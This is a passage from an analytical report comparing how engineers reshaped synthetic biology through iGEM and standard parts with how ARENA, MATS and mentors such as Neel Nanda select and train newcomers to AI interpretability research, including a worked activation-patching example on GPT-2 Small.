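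Endy also borrowed abstraction layers, proposing four levels: DNA, parts, devices and systems. A part performs a basic function, such as binding to DNA, and a device combines parts to do something useful. People working at one level would need only limited information about the others, much as a programmer can write an application without knowing how a transistor works. Engineers could also separate design from manufacture, as the chip industry does. This looked realistic because the price of long pieces of made-to-order DNA had roughly halved in each of the previous three years.

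Endy described four groups in the new field of synthetic biology. Biologists wanted to test their understanding of natural systems by building artificial ones, chemists wanted new molecules, "re-writers" wanted to rebuild genomes in a tidier form, and engineers wanted to make biological systems easier to build. A selection effect would produce roughly this pattern, but Endy sorted people by their aims as much as by their training, so part of the match between the two comes from how he defined the groups.

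### A competition as a training pipeline

iGEM, short for International Genetically Engineered Machine, began in January 2003 as an MIT course in which students designed DNA to make cells blink. It became a competition between five teams in 2004. By 2011 there were 160 teams from 30 countries, according to *Exploring Political Views on Synthetic Biology in the Netherlands*, and *Principles of synthetic biology* counts more than 350 in 2019. Over 430 attended the final in Paris in November 2026, as Imtiaz (2026) reports in *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row*.

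Most entrants are students, not engineers changing career. Imperial College London's 2026 team had 12 members from the natural sciences, medicine and engineering (Knabikaite, *Meet Imperial's 2026 iGem team*, 2026). Teams receive a kit of standard parts, choose their own project and have about ten weeks in the summer to build something that works in living cells. They then document the project on a public website, present it and answer judges' questions.

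The engineers thus supplied the parts and the rules, while many of their students had other backgrounds. If those students went on to ask engineers' questions, the cause was probably training more than selection. Cockerton argues in *Going synthetic*, a thesis on the 2009 iGEM contest, that iGEM "educates and indoctrinates" the next generation of researchers. But Frow and Calvert (2013) found in *Can Simple Biological Systems be Built from Standardized Interchangeable Parts?* that teams had to negotiate between biology, engineering and computer science in ways that the field's engineering rhetoric did not suggest. Neither study followed similar students who stayed out of the contest, so the size of the training effect is unknown.

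The judging rules favoured building things over measuring existing parts. For a silver medal in the main tracks, iGEM (2018) required a new BioBrick that "works as expected" and a sample of it for the Registry. Teams could work towards gold by improving an existing part, basing their design on a model or demonstrating a complete system under realistic conditions. Measuring how an existing part behaved counted only towards bronze.

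Judges now look for a sound engineering process as well as a working device. According to iGEM's *Judging Handbook* (2025), a silver medal requires at least one round of designing, building, testing and learning, and a failed design can count. For gold, a team must impress the judges in three of the 15 prize categories, which include modelling, measurement, hardware, entrepreneurship and new parts. None of the 15 is for a discovery about how an organism works. As a model of good feedback, iGEM quotes one judge's criticism that a team's work "reads more like routine troubleshooting than actual design-driven engineering".

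Toolkits do well under these rules. A team from Vilnius won the undergraduate grand prize in 2017 with a system for keeping up to five separate rings of DNA, called plasmids, in one bacterium. In November 2026, Universität Heidelberg (2026) announced a gold medal for 20 students who made a set of genetic parts for observing and influencing cells with ultrasound.

iGEM has clearly brought people into synthetic biology. Santolini, Blondel and colleagues (2023), in *iGEM*, count 2,406 team entries up to 2018 and 175 start-ups founded by alumni by 2021. Advisers to MIT's 2006 team founded Ginkgo Bioworks. The wider programme also produced results. *Functional Synthetic Biology* describes Endy's four levels as something of a roadmap for the field, which now has many basic parts, several standard ways of joining them, and families of devices that sense, communicate and compute.

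### Parts that behaved differently elsewhere

A standard connector ensures that two pieces of DNA will join, but not that they will work together. In an example Endy gave in 2005, the toggle switch worked in one strain of *E. coli* in a rich broth, and the repressilator worked in another strain in a sparser medium. Nobody knew whether both would work in the same cell, and it took about half an hour just to find out which strains and media the original researchers had used.

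The Registry often lacked this information. Katsnelson, in *Standardize What?*, notes that users need to know, for example, how strongly a part expresses a gene, and that the Registry was weak on such measurements. Kwok (2010), in *Five hard truths for synthetic biology*, reported that contributors had not always tested their parts, and that even tested parts could perform differently depending on the cell type or laboratory conditions. Christina Agapakis, a Harvard graduate student, told Kwok: "There's a lot of biology that gets in the way of the engineering." The collection later grew to over 12,000 parts, most of them still uncharacterised, as one would expect when students earn medals for adding parts and then move on.

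Random variation was visible from the start. Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler, who built the repressilator, saw oscillations in only about 40% of their cells, and sister cells with the same DNA drifted out of sync. Two copies of an electronic circuit, by contrast, usually behave alike.

Davies (2019), in *Real-World Synthetic Biology*, argues that some of these problems come from the analogy with electronics. Wires determine which electronic components affect each other, but proteins diffuse through the cell. Two teams can therefore use the same memory circuit in different parts of a computer, but two copies in one cell would interfere with each other. Standard parts may also make a design larger than it needs to be. This does little harm in a radio, but a cell that wastes energy on an unnecessary protein grows more slowly, so mutants that have disabled the added genes take over the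 culture.

Davies also checked ten synthetic biology products that were on or near the market. Only one, an arsenic sensor, used BioBricks, and it was also the only one known to have used a model to predict its performance. None had a modular design. One team engineered microbes to make a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin by borrowing enzymes from other organisms, adding them step by step and keeping the strains that performed best.

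This is strong evidence that commercial success did not require standard parts, but weaker evidence that the parts were useless, because nine of the ten products were enzymes or metabolic pathways, which fit easily into existing industry and have little need for switches or oscillators. It also doesn't show that engineers in general were poor guides to biology, since Jay Keasling, who led the artemisinin work, trained as a chemical engineer. The more relevant difference was between people used to assembling circuits from catalogued components and people used to adjusting a process they only partly understood.

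### What the failures taught

Endy and his colleagues knew about most of these difficulties. His 2005 article lists unexplained variation and evolution among the four main obstacles to engineering biology, and he admitted his priorities might be wrong. He argued that failed designs would be valuable because they would expose the most important gaps in biologists' understanding. Church et al. (2014) likewise describe small artificial networks as a way to test hypotheses about natural ones.

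The repressilator bears this out, because its unreliability led to a basic discovery about cells. In 2002 Elowitz and other colleagues put genes for two fluorescent proteins of different colours under identical control in the same bacterium. If cells differed only because some were larger or better fed, both colours would have been brighter or dimmer together. But the balance of colours also varied from cell to cell, which showed that gene expression is itself partly random. Making that discovery required investigating the unreliability, which a student team with ten weeks to finish seldom has time to do.

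Engineers also reduced some context effects by redesigning the parts. Endy had warned that a cell's RNA might fold up where two parts meet and hide the site at which the cell starts making a protein. In 2013, 13 years after the first circuits, Vivek Mutalik, Endy, Keasling and others reported a design that addressed this problem. They put a short extra coding sequence in front of each gene, so that the machinery translating that sequence would unfold the RNA before reaching the gene. In *E. coli*, expression then came within a factor of two of the target about 93% of the time.

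iGEM now asks its judges to consider whether a part works only in a particular host or environment, and gives tests across several strains and media as an example of good practice. Those are the tests that would have answered Endy's question about combining the toggle switch and the repressilator. It also compares biological engineers to people who find a wrecked alien spacecraft and must take it apart before they can use its technology. Teams no longer need to submit a part to win a medal, though this may owe as much to cheap made-to-order DNA, which makes standard connectors less necessary, as to any lesson about context.

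### A course that changed its syllabus

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where the phage course began in 1945, launched a summer course in synthetic biology in 2013. According to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* (Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), sixteen students spend the first week learning standard techniques. In the second week they do two three-day projects, which they choose from the instructors' current research.

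In its first year the course taught students to control bacterial genes with chemicals and light. The instructors added CRISPR gene editing in human cells in 2014, and yeast later. Work from the 2014 course led to a paper on how chromatin, the packaging around DNA, affects editing in human cells, a clear case of context dependence. In a recent exercise, students build many versions of a pathway with different control elements and use linear regression to find the best design. This resembles the artemisinin project more than choosing parts from a catalogue. Haynes and colleagues still call predictable behaviour "a persisting challenge".

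However, the course has also made heavy use of cell-free systems, in which genes are expressed in a test tube of cell extract, so it has not moved steadily towards more realistic biology. These systems give results in hours, which suits a two-week course, but they leave out the living host that causes much of the trouble. As with phage, fast experiments have an advantage in teaching whether or not they address the most important question.

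The syllabus is better evidence of what established researchers thought newcomers should know than of how the course affected them. Instructors bring their own projects, so teaching tends to follow the field. They also favour applicants who have already started their careers. Of the 143 alumni from 2013 to 2023, 43 took jobs in industrial biotechnology, but many would probably have done so anyway.

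### What to expect from programmers

If programmers entering interpretability behaved like the engineers who entered biology, we would expect them to produce shared tools and striking demonstrations quickly, and beginners to do real work within weeks. The programmers would probably prefer convenient systems and components that seem to have one fixed function. They would know that a component might behave differently on other texts, in another model or after another training run, but would tend to put off checking. Public collections of components would grow faster than people tested the entries. Corrections would come largely from insiders, perhaps after a decade, or sooner if mentors and reviewers gave credit for repeating a result in a new setting.

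Two differences between the fields could change the timing. A researcher can copy a neural network exactly and rerun it in seconds, so checking a component in a new context takes far less work than moving a gene to another strain. But a synthetic biologist can tell that a design has failed when the cells do not blink, while someone who reverse-engineers a finished network gets no such warning, so a mistaken explanation may last until somebody tries to use it.

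If biologists and statisticians who enter interpretability skip the same checks as programmers, the courses, the incentives or the difficulty of the work are more likely causes than a background in programming.

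## Who enters interpretability and how they are selected

Software engineers are a minority of the people who take ARENA, the coding course with which many newcomers to interpretability begin. ARENA has published comparable figures for five courses since autumn 2024. Of the 143 people who took them, at least 32 had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year, while 41 held or were studying for a doctorate. Contrary to common belief, then, the field does not recruit mostly people who have worked as engineers. It is closer to the truth that it recruits people with engineering skills, since ARENA gave applicants to all five courses a programming test.

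### Five ARENA intakes

| Course | Dates | Applications | Participants | Over a year as software engineers | Held or pursuing a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | about 350 | 33 | at least 10 (30%) | 4 (12%) |
| ARENA 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 5 (18%) | 11 (39%) |
| ARENA 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 7 (26%) |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 7 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
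| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 4 (15%) | 12 (46%) |

The 2024 figure for engineers is a minimum, because ARENA included only people with more than four years' experience in that count. ARENA later reported about 330 applications for the 5.0 course. The groups are so small that three people can change a percentage by more than ten points.

ARENA says its earlier courses leaned towards mid-career engineers who wanted to change field, and that its eighth was a departure from this. Its description of the earlier courses fits the 2024 one best. The next course had twice as many people with or working towards doctorates as experienced engineers. In the eighth, only one participant was working as a software engineer on arrival, while eight were doctoral students and another eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

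Participants probably included more programmers than their job titles suggest. A particle physicist, for example, may have spent years writing code to analyse collisions without holding a software job. ARENA prepares people for AI safety in general and spends only about a week on interpretability, so its intake is a rough guide to who enters interpretability research.

ARENA described its two main criteria in almost the same words from the fifth course to the eighth: likelihood of pursuing AI safety rather than general AI development, and technical aptitude, especially in programming. Yet the share of doctoral researchers fell from 39% to about a quarter and then rose to 46%. Differences in who applied probably explain much of this, though the selectors may also have weighed the criteria differently. After the fifth course, ARENA said it had not set out to admit more doctoral researchers,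 but that giving credit for engagement with AI safety might have had that effect. In the next round, undergraduates did unexpectedly well, and their number rose from one to four.

### How ARENA filled its eighth course

ARENA advertised the course on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and on its own mailing list. It chose these narrow channels to reach people who already knew something about AI safety. Advertising this way selects for contact with the AI safety community before anyone applies. A neuroscientist who has spent ten years studying what brain cells respond to might be well suited to interpretability but never see the notice, and ARENA cannot count such people.

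The application form for ARENA's following course came next, between 24 February and 8 March 2026, and took up to 90 minutes. ARENA told applicants that it liked to see real concern about AI safety and a clear idea of how they might contribute. Written answers show whether someone can explain a plan, but they are weaker evidence of commitment, since an applicant who has read the right blogs can sound committed. Commitment matters to ARENA because the skills it teaches are just as useful for making AI more powerful. One way to be confident that people will work in safety is to admit those who already do, and six of the 26 who finished had secured full-time safety jobs before the course began.

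Applicants who got through the form took a coding test between 19 March and 5 April. ARENA called the test for its previous course "Leetcode-style", after a website of short programming puzzles that many technology companies use in hiring. Each puzzle specifies what a program must do, and a computer checks the answer against hidden examples. A good score shows that someone can turn a clear specification into working code. Interpretability researchers also have to decide what to specify and question results from code that runs correctly, which puzzles with known answers don't test. For example, a linear probe might seem to distinguish true statements from false ones, but if the true statements in the data happen to be shorter, the probe may have learned about length instead.

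ARENA held interviews from 6 to 10 April, which it describes as online conversations about an applicant's background and interest in the course. Unlike with a written form, an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, but they learn little about how the applicant would respond to weeks of failed experiments. ARENA has not published how many people it interviewed or how it scored them, and in 2024 it withheld some details of its selection process to protect future rounds.

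ARENA sent out its decisions on 15 April. Its report lists 30 offers in one place and 35 in another, so about 5% or 6% of applicants received an offer. The higher figure fits the report's statement that eight people could not attend, since 27 started. One of the 27 left partway through.

ARENA's course requires up to five weeks full time in London and offers no stipend, though it pays for travel, housing and food. This puts people with children or an inflexible employer at a disadvantage. An Australian programme, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), taught much of the same material on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants based on their written applications, and 19 completed the course.

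TARA's completion rate suggests that a course like this may not need a demanding entrance test to find people who can finish it. However, participants only had to attend ten sessions and do a project to finish, and they had paid a refundable deposit. Some complained that they had been paired with people at a different level. TARA's organisers said they would consider adding a coding test and interviews.

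### What a coding test selects besides coding

A test can change the make-up of a field in respects that it was never meant to measure. Suppose a programme ranks its applicants by coding score alone and admits the top 5%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, those admitted will score on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. For any other trait that rises in a straight line with the score, the expected difference between the entrants and the applicants is

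*difference = 2.06 × r*

in standard deviations of that trait, where *r* is its correlation with the score. If skill at designing experiments has a correlation of 0.3 with coding score, entrants will be about 0.6 standard deviations better at it than the average applicant. If the correlation is zero, they will be no better at all.

The formula also applies to tastes. People who enjoy coding puzzles may prefer research problems with quick and definite answers. If that preference had a correlation of 0.3 with applicants' scores, the average entrant would prefer such problems more strongly than about 73% of applicants. A selection effect could arise this way even in a field that admits physicists, neuroscientists and engineers. More competition would add little to it, since admitting the top 10% would already put the entrants' average score 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

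None of the programmes has published such a correlation, so the size of the effect is unknown. ARENA also considers more than the score, which would weaken the effect. Comparing test scores with participants' later research would be a start, but it would cover only people who had done well on the test.

### Admission to MATS

MATS, whose fellows do research under a mentor, lists engineers and technical leads from industry, undergraduates, doctoral students and policy professionals among its usual backgrounds. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 48% of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 were still studying for a degree. Their categories do not show how many fellows had been engineers. For autumn 2026, MATS looked for strong reasoning and research potential in technical applicants who were new to machine learning. Like ARENA, it also wants people committed to reducing the risks of AI.

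MATS has recently changed how it chooses among them. In 2025 applicants applied separately to each stream, the places offered by one mentor or group, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. The summer 2026 cohort was far larger, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time for that cohort, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. In the round that closed in September 2026, applicants for experimental work had to pass one or two standard assessments of technical implementation and "research taste", the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, before they could apply to particular streams.

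Central assessment is fairer to applicants who don't know what a particular mentor likes, and it saves mentors a lot of reading. It probably also reduces variety, because a mentor with unusual views could previously admit someone whom every other mentor would have turned down. Now that person must first do well on a shared test, and people already in the field decide what counts as good taste.

Having applicants do some research tests them more directly on the work itself. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has taught many newcomers to interpretability, has long selected people for his mentoring stream this way. In his 2025 call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. About 32 people then entered a paid five-week trial,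 which ended with two weeks of research in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects went on to the main programme.

This procedure tests much that a coding puzzle does not, including how applicants choose a question and whether they are willing to doubt a result. It has also admitted people from varied backgrounds. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* lists professors, start-up founders and undergraduates without interpretability experience among Nanda's past fellows. The call for the following round, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), appeared on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms that is well outside the usual AI safety channels.

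But a project that must yield something within 20 hours, or two weeks, favours questions that can be answered in that time, so someone whose best idea needs three months of reading has to choose another. The call also came with a list of recommended problems and advice on what makes a good application. Applicants would be sensible to follow this guidance, so the trial partly measures how well they work on problems that Nanda already finds promising. A mentor probably can't avoid this, since he has to judge the results.

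The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group in Berkeley that takes a mathematical approach to explaining neural networks, gives applicants for its research posts a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles and invites those who pass to spend a day on site. ARC also wants some practical skill. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists basic engineering experience, such as running experiments on small networks, for ARC's MATS fellows. Programming ability is therefore a nearly universal requirement, though programmes differ considerably in how much weight they give it.

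### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff asked 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, what kind of researcher AI safety needed most. They spoke to each person for between 30 minutes and two hours and promised them anonymity. They then described three types of researcher. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory with experiment. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do it but contribute most as managers and communicators.

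Most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies needed Iterators to run long lists of experiments that nobody had time for. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first, and had little use for more Connectors because most of these organisations had formed around one founder's idea. Academics valued Connectors more but still mainly wanted Iterators. Only organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised Amplifiers, because they had become too large to run informally.

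Funders of independent research had a similar preference. They said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones. MATS concluded that it should favour Iterators, who were relatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. To recognise stronger Iterators, it suggested looking for more papers or code contributions among researchers with equal time in academia and work of similar quality, and for faster completion among people with the same score on a programming test.

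A field that recruits on this basis will make quick progress on questions that someone already knows how to test. For example, a researcher can test whether certain activations make a model refuse a request by changing them and checking the model's answer, which takes minutes. It is much harder to design an experiment to determine what would count as a complete explanation of the refusal. An Iterator could spend months on that question without producing the papers or code that MATS proposed to use as evidence of talent. We should therefore expect a field of Iterators to have many detailed findings and relatively few people working on what they mean.

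The MATS staff's examples weaken this prediction. They classed Nanda and Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, as Iterators, and both have done much to set the field's agenda. The staff also expected Iterators to become more selective and ambitious with experience. If so, favouring Iterators would mainly delay new questions, which would come from people who had developed their judgement by working on the old ones.

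The findings also call for caution because the interviewees worked across AI safety, and the published summary does not separate the answers from people in interpretability. The interviewees also disagreed about what the field would need later. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone with a truly new idea might have to found an organisation, and a survey of employers will not measure demand for founders.

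Even so, the study shows how employers' needs can change a field through its admissions. Employers wanted Iterators, so MATS decided to admit more of them. If the agenda shifted soon after the admission criteria changed, a selection effect would seem the obvious explanation, although employers had caused the change in criteria.

### How much engineering the work requires

The simplest defence of these filters is that the work requires programming. In *ARENA 2.0* (2023), O'Rourke and McDougall called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for people starting out in AI safety. Many of their participants were undergraduates, and some had not covered transformers in their university courses. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted the organisers directly after the course to ask about promising participants.

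The need for software skills is greatest at the large companies. MATS's interviewees said that almost every research role there required strong ones, because newcomers had to navigate an enormous existing codebase. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that the team's 2024 study of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet would have been impossible without engineers to solve the problems of scale. Engineering matters in small projects too, because a bug that makes a researcher patch activations from the wrong layer may produce a plot that looks like a discovery.

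These are good reasons to require competence, but weaker reasons to prefer the fastest programmer among competent candidates. While Anthropic's team stressed its need for engineers, it also described managers as its most important vacancy. Much of the specialised skill can also be learned quickly. During the five-week eighth ARENA course, participants' average self-rating in PyTorch, the software library most of them would use to build neural networks, rose from 4.3 to 7.0 out of 10. Self-ratings are weak evidence, and the participants had already passed a Python test, so a complete beginner might not learn as fast.

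Coding speed may also be becoming less valuable. When ARENA asked participants what else the course should cover, one of the most frequent requests was for agentic coding, in which a researcher directs an AI system that writes and runs the code. Researchers who work this way still need to read code and notice when it does the wrong thing, but they have less need to write it quickly from memory, which is much of what timed puzzles test.

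The work seems to justify requiring a minimum level of programming skill, and a higher level for people who will work on the largest models. Ranking people who meet the minimum by coding ability is harder to justify, unless that ability also predicts good research.

### What happens when researchers change field

Someone who comes to interpretability from particle physics or epidemiology has to leave most of their expertise behind. *Science of science*, a review of research on how scientists work, concludes that scientists generally avoid the risk of changing topics and study what they already know, which limits what their fields discover. If newcomers to interpretability behave the same way, they will probably choose questions close to their old ones.

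The largest study of such moves is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited over the previous three years. If *a* and *b* are lists of how often each journal appears in the new and the earlier work, the size of the move is

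*pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

where *a · b* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The same mix of journals gives 0, and no journals in common gives 1. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites A and C equally has a pivot of 0.5.

Hill and colleagues then checked how often papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were, against about 2% of those with the largest. The decline appeared in nearly every field and grew steeper over five decades. People may change direction because their old work is going badly, so the researchers also looked at unexpected events that affected research, such as the retraction of papers that others had relied on and the arrival of COVID-19, and still found the penalty.

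The causes are less clear. An outsider's paper may attract few citations because it is weak, or because the people who might cite it have never heard of the author. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee who reviewed an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the benefits of changing direction needed more attention. The referee also suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

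A more basic limitation for interpretability is that the study measures how well work is received after a move, whereas a selection effect concerns which question the mover chooses. A physicist who brings a neglected question into the field and one who joins a crowded project could have the same pivot score. Many entrants would have no score, because undergraduates and software engineers have rarely published anything. Interpretability researchers also put much of their work on company websites and blogs, which databases of journal articles cover poorly. Even with an average penalty, a few moves can be very successful, such as Delbrück's from physics to phage research.

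The study does provide a plausible incentive. If moving far from earlier work reduces citations, a newcomer who has already published can limit the loss by choosing a question to which their old expertise still applies. For example, a statistician might test whether probes generalise, and a neuroscientist might compare features with the responses of brain cells. These choices would produce the differences by background expected from a selection effect. But the penalty could equally discourage experienced researchers from entering at all, leaving the field to people with less to lose.

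Researchers still have an incentive to specialise after they enter a field. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared biomedical researchers' more specialised periods with their own less specialised ones. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation was associated with 25.7% more citations per paper. The reward was smaller later in researchers' careers, but it did not become a penalty at any career stage studied.

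If the same holds in interpretability, the pressure to stay with one topic is strongest for people early in their careers, who make up much of the intake. Many of them take that topic from a course or a mentor, so rewarding specialisation could prolong the influence of their first teachers, even on people who arrived with different interests.

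## Courses, code libraries and small models

Researchers can readily reuse a method they know well, but they may need months to prepare for a question that requires a different one. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura described how such differences in preparation time helped redirect a large field. Around 1980, American laboratories with little in common began to study the same kind of gene with the same techniques. Interpretability researchers also share techniques, which newcomers learn from a coding course, a software library and a small model released in 2019.

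### How cancer researchers came to study oncogenes

Fujimura interviewed scientists, students, funders and company managers, observed laboratories and took part in courses on tumour biology. Until the mid-1970s, specialists in hormones, immunity, chemotherapy and inherited traits all worked on cancer, while molecular biologists played only a small part.

Fujimura found that scientists looked for doable problems. A problem is doable if existing techniques can solve it, the laboratory has the staff and equipment or can get them cheaply, and somebody who matters to the scientist's career wants the answer. An important problem can fail to meet any of these conditions. One tumour virologist told her that funders would turn down anyone who asked them to wait five years for progress.

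Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists work on many new problems by cutting, joining and copying DNA from different species. The techniques soon became easier to use. Walter Gilbert, who had helped invent a way of reading DNA sequences, tested the method by giving a gene to a student who had never read one. The student worked out about 1,000 units of its sequence in seven months. By 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had published a manual of procedures. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order, and by 1986 they also sold machines that did much of the reading.

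The techniques spread together with oncogene theory, which holds that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer. Researchers relied on the theory to decide which genes to examine and how to interpret the results, and on the techniques to do the experiments. Fujimura uses the term "standardised package", or "standard package", for a theory combined with routine methods that many laboratories can adopt. One researcher described the work to her as a fixed sequence of identifying a protein that makes normal cells cancerous, copying its gene, then reading the gene. The researcher said, "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information."

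Early oncogene researchers also gave away their materials. One laboratory had a technician working full time to make and send out DNA for detecting two oncogenes, until the laboratory gave its stocks to a national collection that took orders from anyone.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) listed 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in funding in 1983, and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be older work under a new label, because the NIH had no oncogene category before 1983. But its support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

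New recruits account for only part of the change, since established tumour virologists moved too. An expert committee severely criticised their main funding programme in 1974, and the National Cancer Institute broke it up in 1980. Money also attracted students, one of whom left immunology for oncogene research after a professor advised, "There's the funding, go for it." This looks like a demand effect in which the package determined where people could most easily go.

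Other research lost out, with the institute cutting its chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, though its director said the reasons were scientific. A senior scientist complained to Fujimura that beginners avoided the fundamental problems because they needed quick data to win their first grant. Fujimura does not estimate what cancer researchers would have found otherwise. The theory was a good one, and J. Michael Bishop, one of its leading advocates, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for discovering where these genes come from. A field can take up an important question because it is convenient to study, but just as many people could have taken up a minor question for the same reason.

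### The standard package in interpretability

Most introductory courses are based on the theory that networks contain features connected into circuits, and that people can understand both. They teach patching, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens, a free Python library that Nanda created, makes these methods routine.

Most software for running a language model returns the output and discards the activations. TransformerLens names each activation, saves it on request and lets the researcher attach a function, called a hook, that changes the activation before the model continues. Patching then takes a few lines of code. Nanda keeps the code in a TransformerLens demonstration notebook simple and generic so that readers can paste it into projects on other tasks and models.

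The notebook is about how GPT-2 Small picks which of two names correctly completes a sentence, a task called indirect object identification. In 2022 researchers traced this ability to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the separate units that carry out the attention step. Nanda lists it as a well-understood circuit in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The circuit is the main case study in *Week 8* of a university course at Northeastern, and an optional exercise in *Unit 2* from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety.

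ARENA turned the notebook into exercises too. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the course writer starts, where possible, from published code, such as Nanda's notebook or Anthropic's notebook on superposition. After reproducing the main results, often in one intense weekend, the writer divides the code into exercises that each test one idea. Each section should end with something satisfying, such as a plot or text from the model. A good topic belongs to an active area of research, teaches both theory and coding, and needs little computing power.

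These are sensible criteria for a course, but they favour questions that earlier work has already made easy to study. For example, ARENA left out causal tracing, an influential method for finding where a model recalls a fact. Few researchers were still developing it, and students would have had to follow an exact procedure without meeting many new ideas. That can make a dull exercise, even though careful execution matters a great deal in research.

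According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, interpretability is ARENA's largest chapter, with 12 exercise sets. The chapters on reinforcement learning, model evaluation and alignment science have five each. Four of the 12 sets concern very small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as checking whether brackets match. Nobody is likely to finish all 12 sets in the one week the taught course spends on interpretability. In June 2026, some participants got through only about half of the material intended for that week.

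When ARENA also asked that group whether the course had changed their career goals, 18 of the 26 said it had, at least partly, and four called the change significant. These answers are consistent with a training effect, but the published results do not show which topics people moved towards. Participants also ate lunch with working researchers every day, which may have influenced them as much as the exercises did. Comparing them with Northeastern's students would not resolve this question, because both courses use the same circuit in the same model.

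### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Nanda's 2025 guide to entering the field recommends spending no more than a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, it recommends working on longer projects in sprints of a week or two, and dropping a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks really promising. The guide warns people from academia in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

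Nanda thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because experiments produce results quickly and need little computing power. He sorts research skills by how soon learners find out whether they have done well. Someone who runs an experiment badly may notice within minutes, but discovering that a research question was a poor choice can take months. He therefore advises newcomers to learn the skills with quick feedback first, and meanwhile to get a research question from a mentor or by extending a published paper.

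This is good advice for learning, since a beginner learns more from 20 small failures than from one large one. But it also means that other people choose many of a newcomer's first questions, and that these questions have to be short, as in Nanda's admission trial. Nanda expects newcomers to develop the judgement to choose their own later.

Lists of open problems also help people who do not know where to begin. At the end of 2022 Nanda published 200 open problems, grouped by topic and graded by difficulty. More recently he helped write a list about model organisms, which are networks deliberately trained to show a trait under study. Such lists can give beginners more choices, but they can also draw many beginners to the same few topics. Nanda warns in his guide that newcomers who catch up through the literature often join a fad as it ends, and he gives small refinements to sparse autoencoders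 as a recent example.

### Patching a name, step by step

The standard patching exercise uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". The model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Mary's logit minus John's measures how much more probable the right answer is than the wrong one. Probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the logit, so if the difference is 3, the model assigns "Mary" *e*³, or about 20, times the probability of "John".

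The researcher then makes a corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Suppose the difference between the same two logits is now −3. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

Finally, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one vector inside the model with the vector saved from the original, or clean, run. Suppose the difference rises to 1.5. The recovery score is

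*recovery = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3))/(3 − (−3)) = 4.5/6 = 0.75*

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for Mary. The prompt has 14 tokens and the model has 12 layers, so patching each position in each layer takes 168 short runs. The resulting grid of coloured squares shows where the information about the names travels.

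If one component passes the name to another, patching either might give a score of 0.75. Scores for different components therefore need not add up to 1, and a score of 0.75 does not mean that the patched vector is responsible for 75% of the result.

The result also depends on the scale. If the researcher uses probabilities instead of logits and considers only the two names, Mary's share of the probability is about 95% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 82% after patching, so the recovery is 0.85. The choice of corrupted prompt matters as well. Some component may detect that the next word should be a name, but because it does this in both prompts, patching it changes nothing and it will not show up in the grid.

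### Cheap questions and expensive ones

Someone who has done this exercise can ask the next question of the same kind almost for nothing. Other questions cost far more.

| Question | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Which attention heads in GPT-2 Small help to choose the name? | A free online notebook and an afternoon |
| Can a linear probe separate true statements from false ones? | A medium-sized open model, labelled statements and a day or two |
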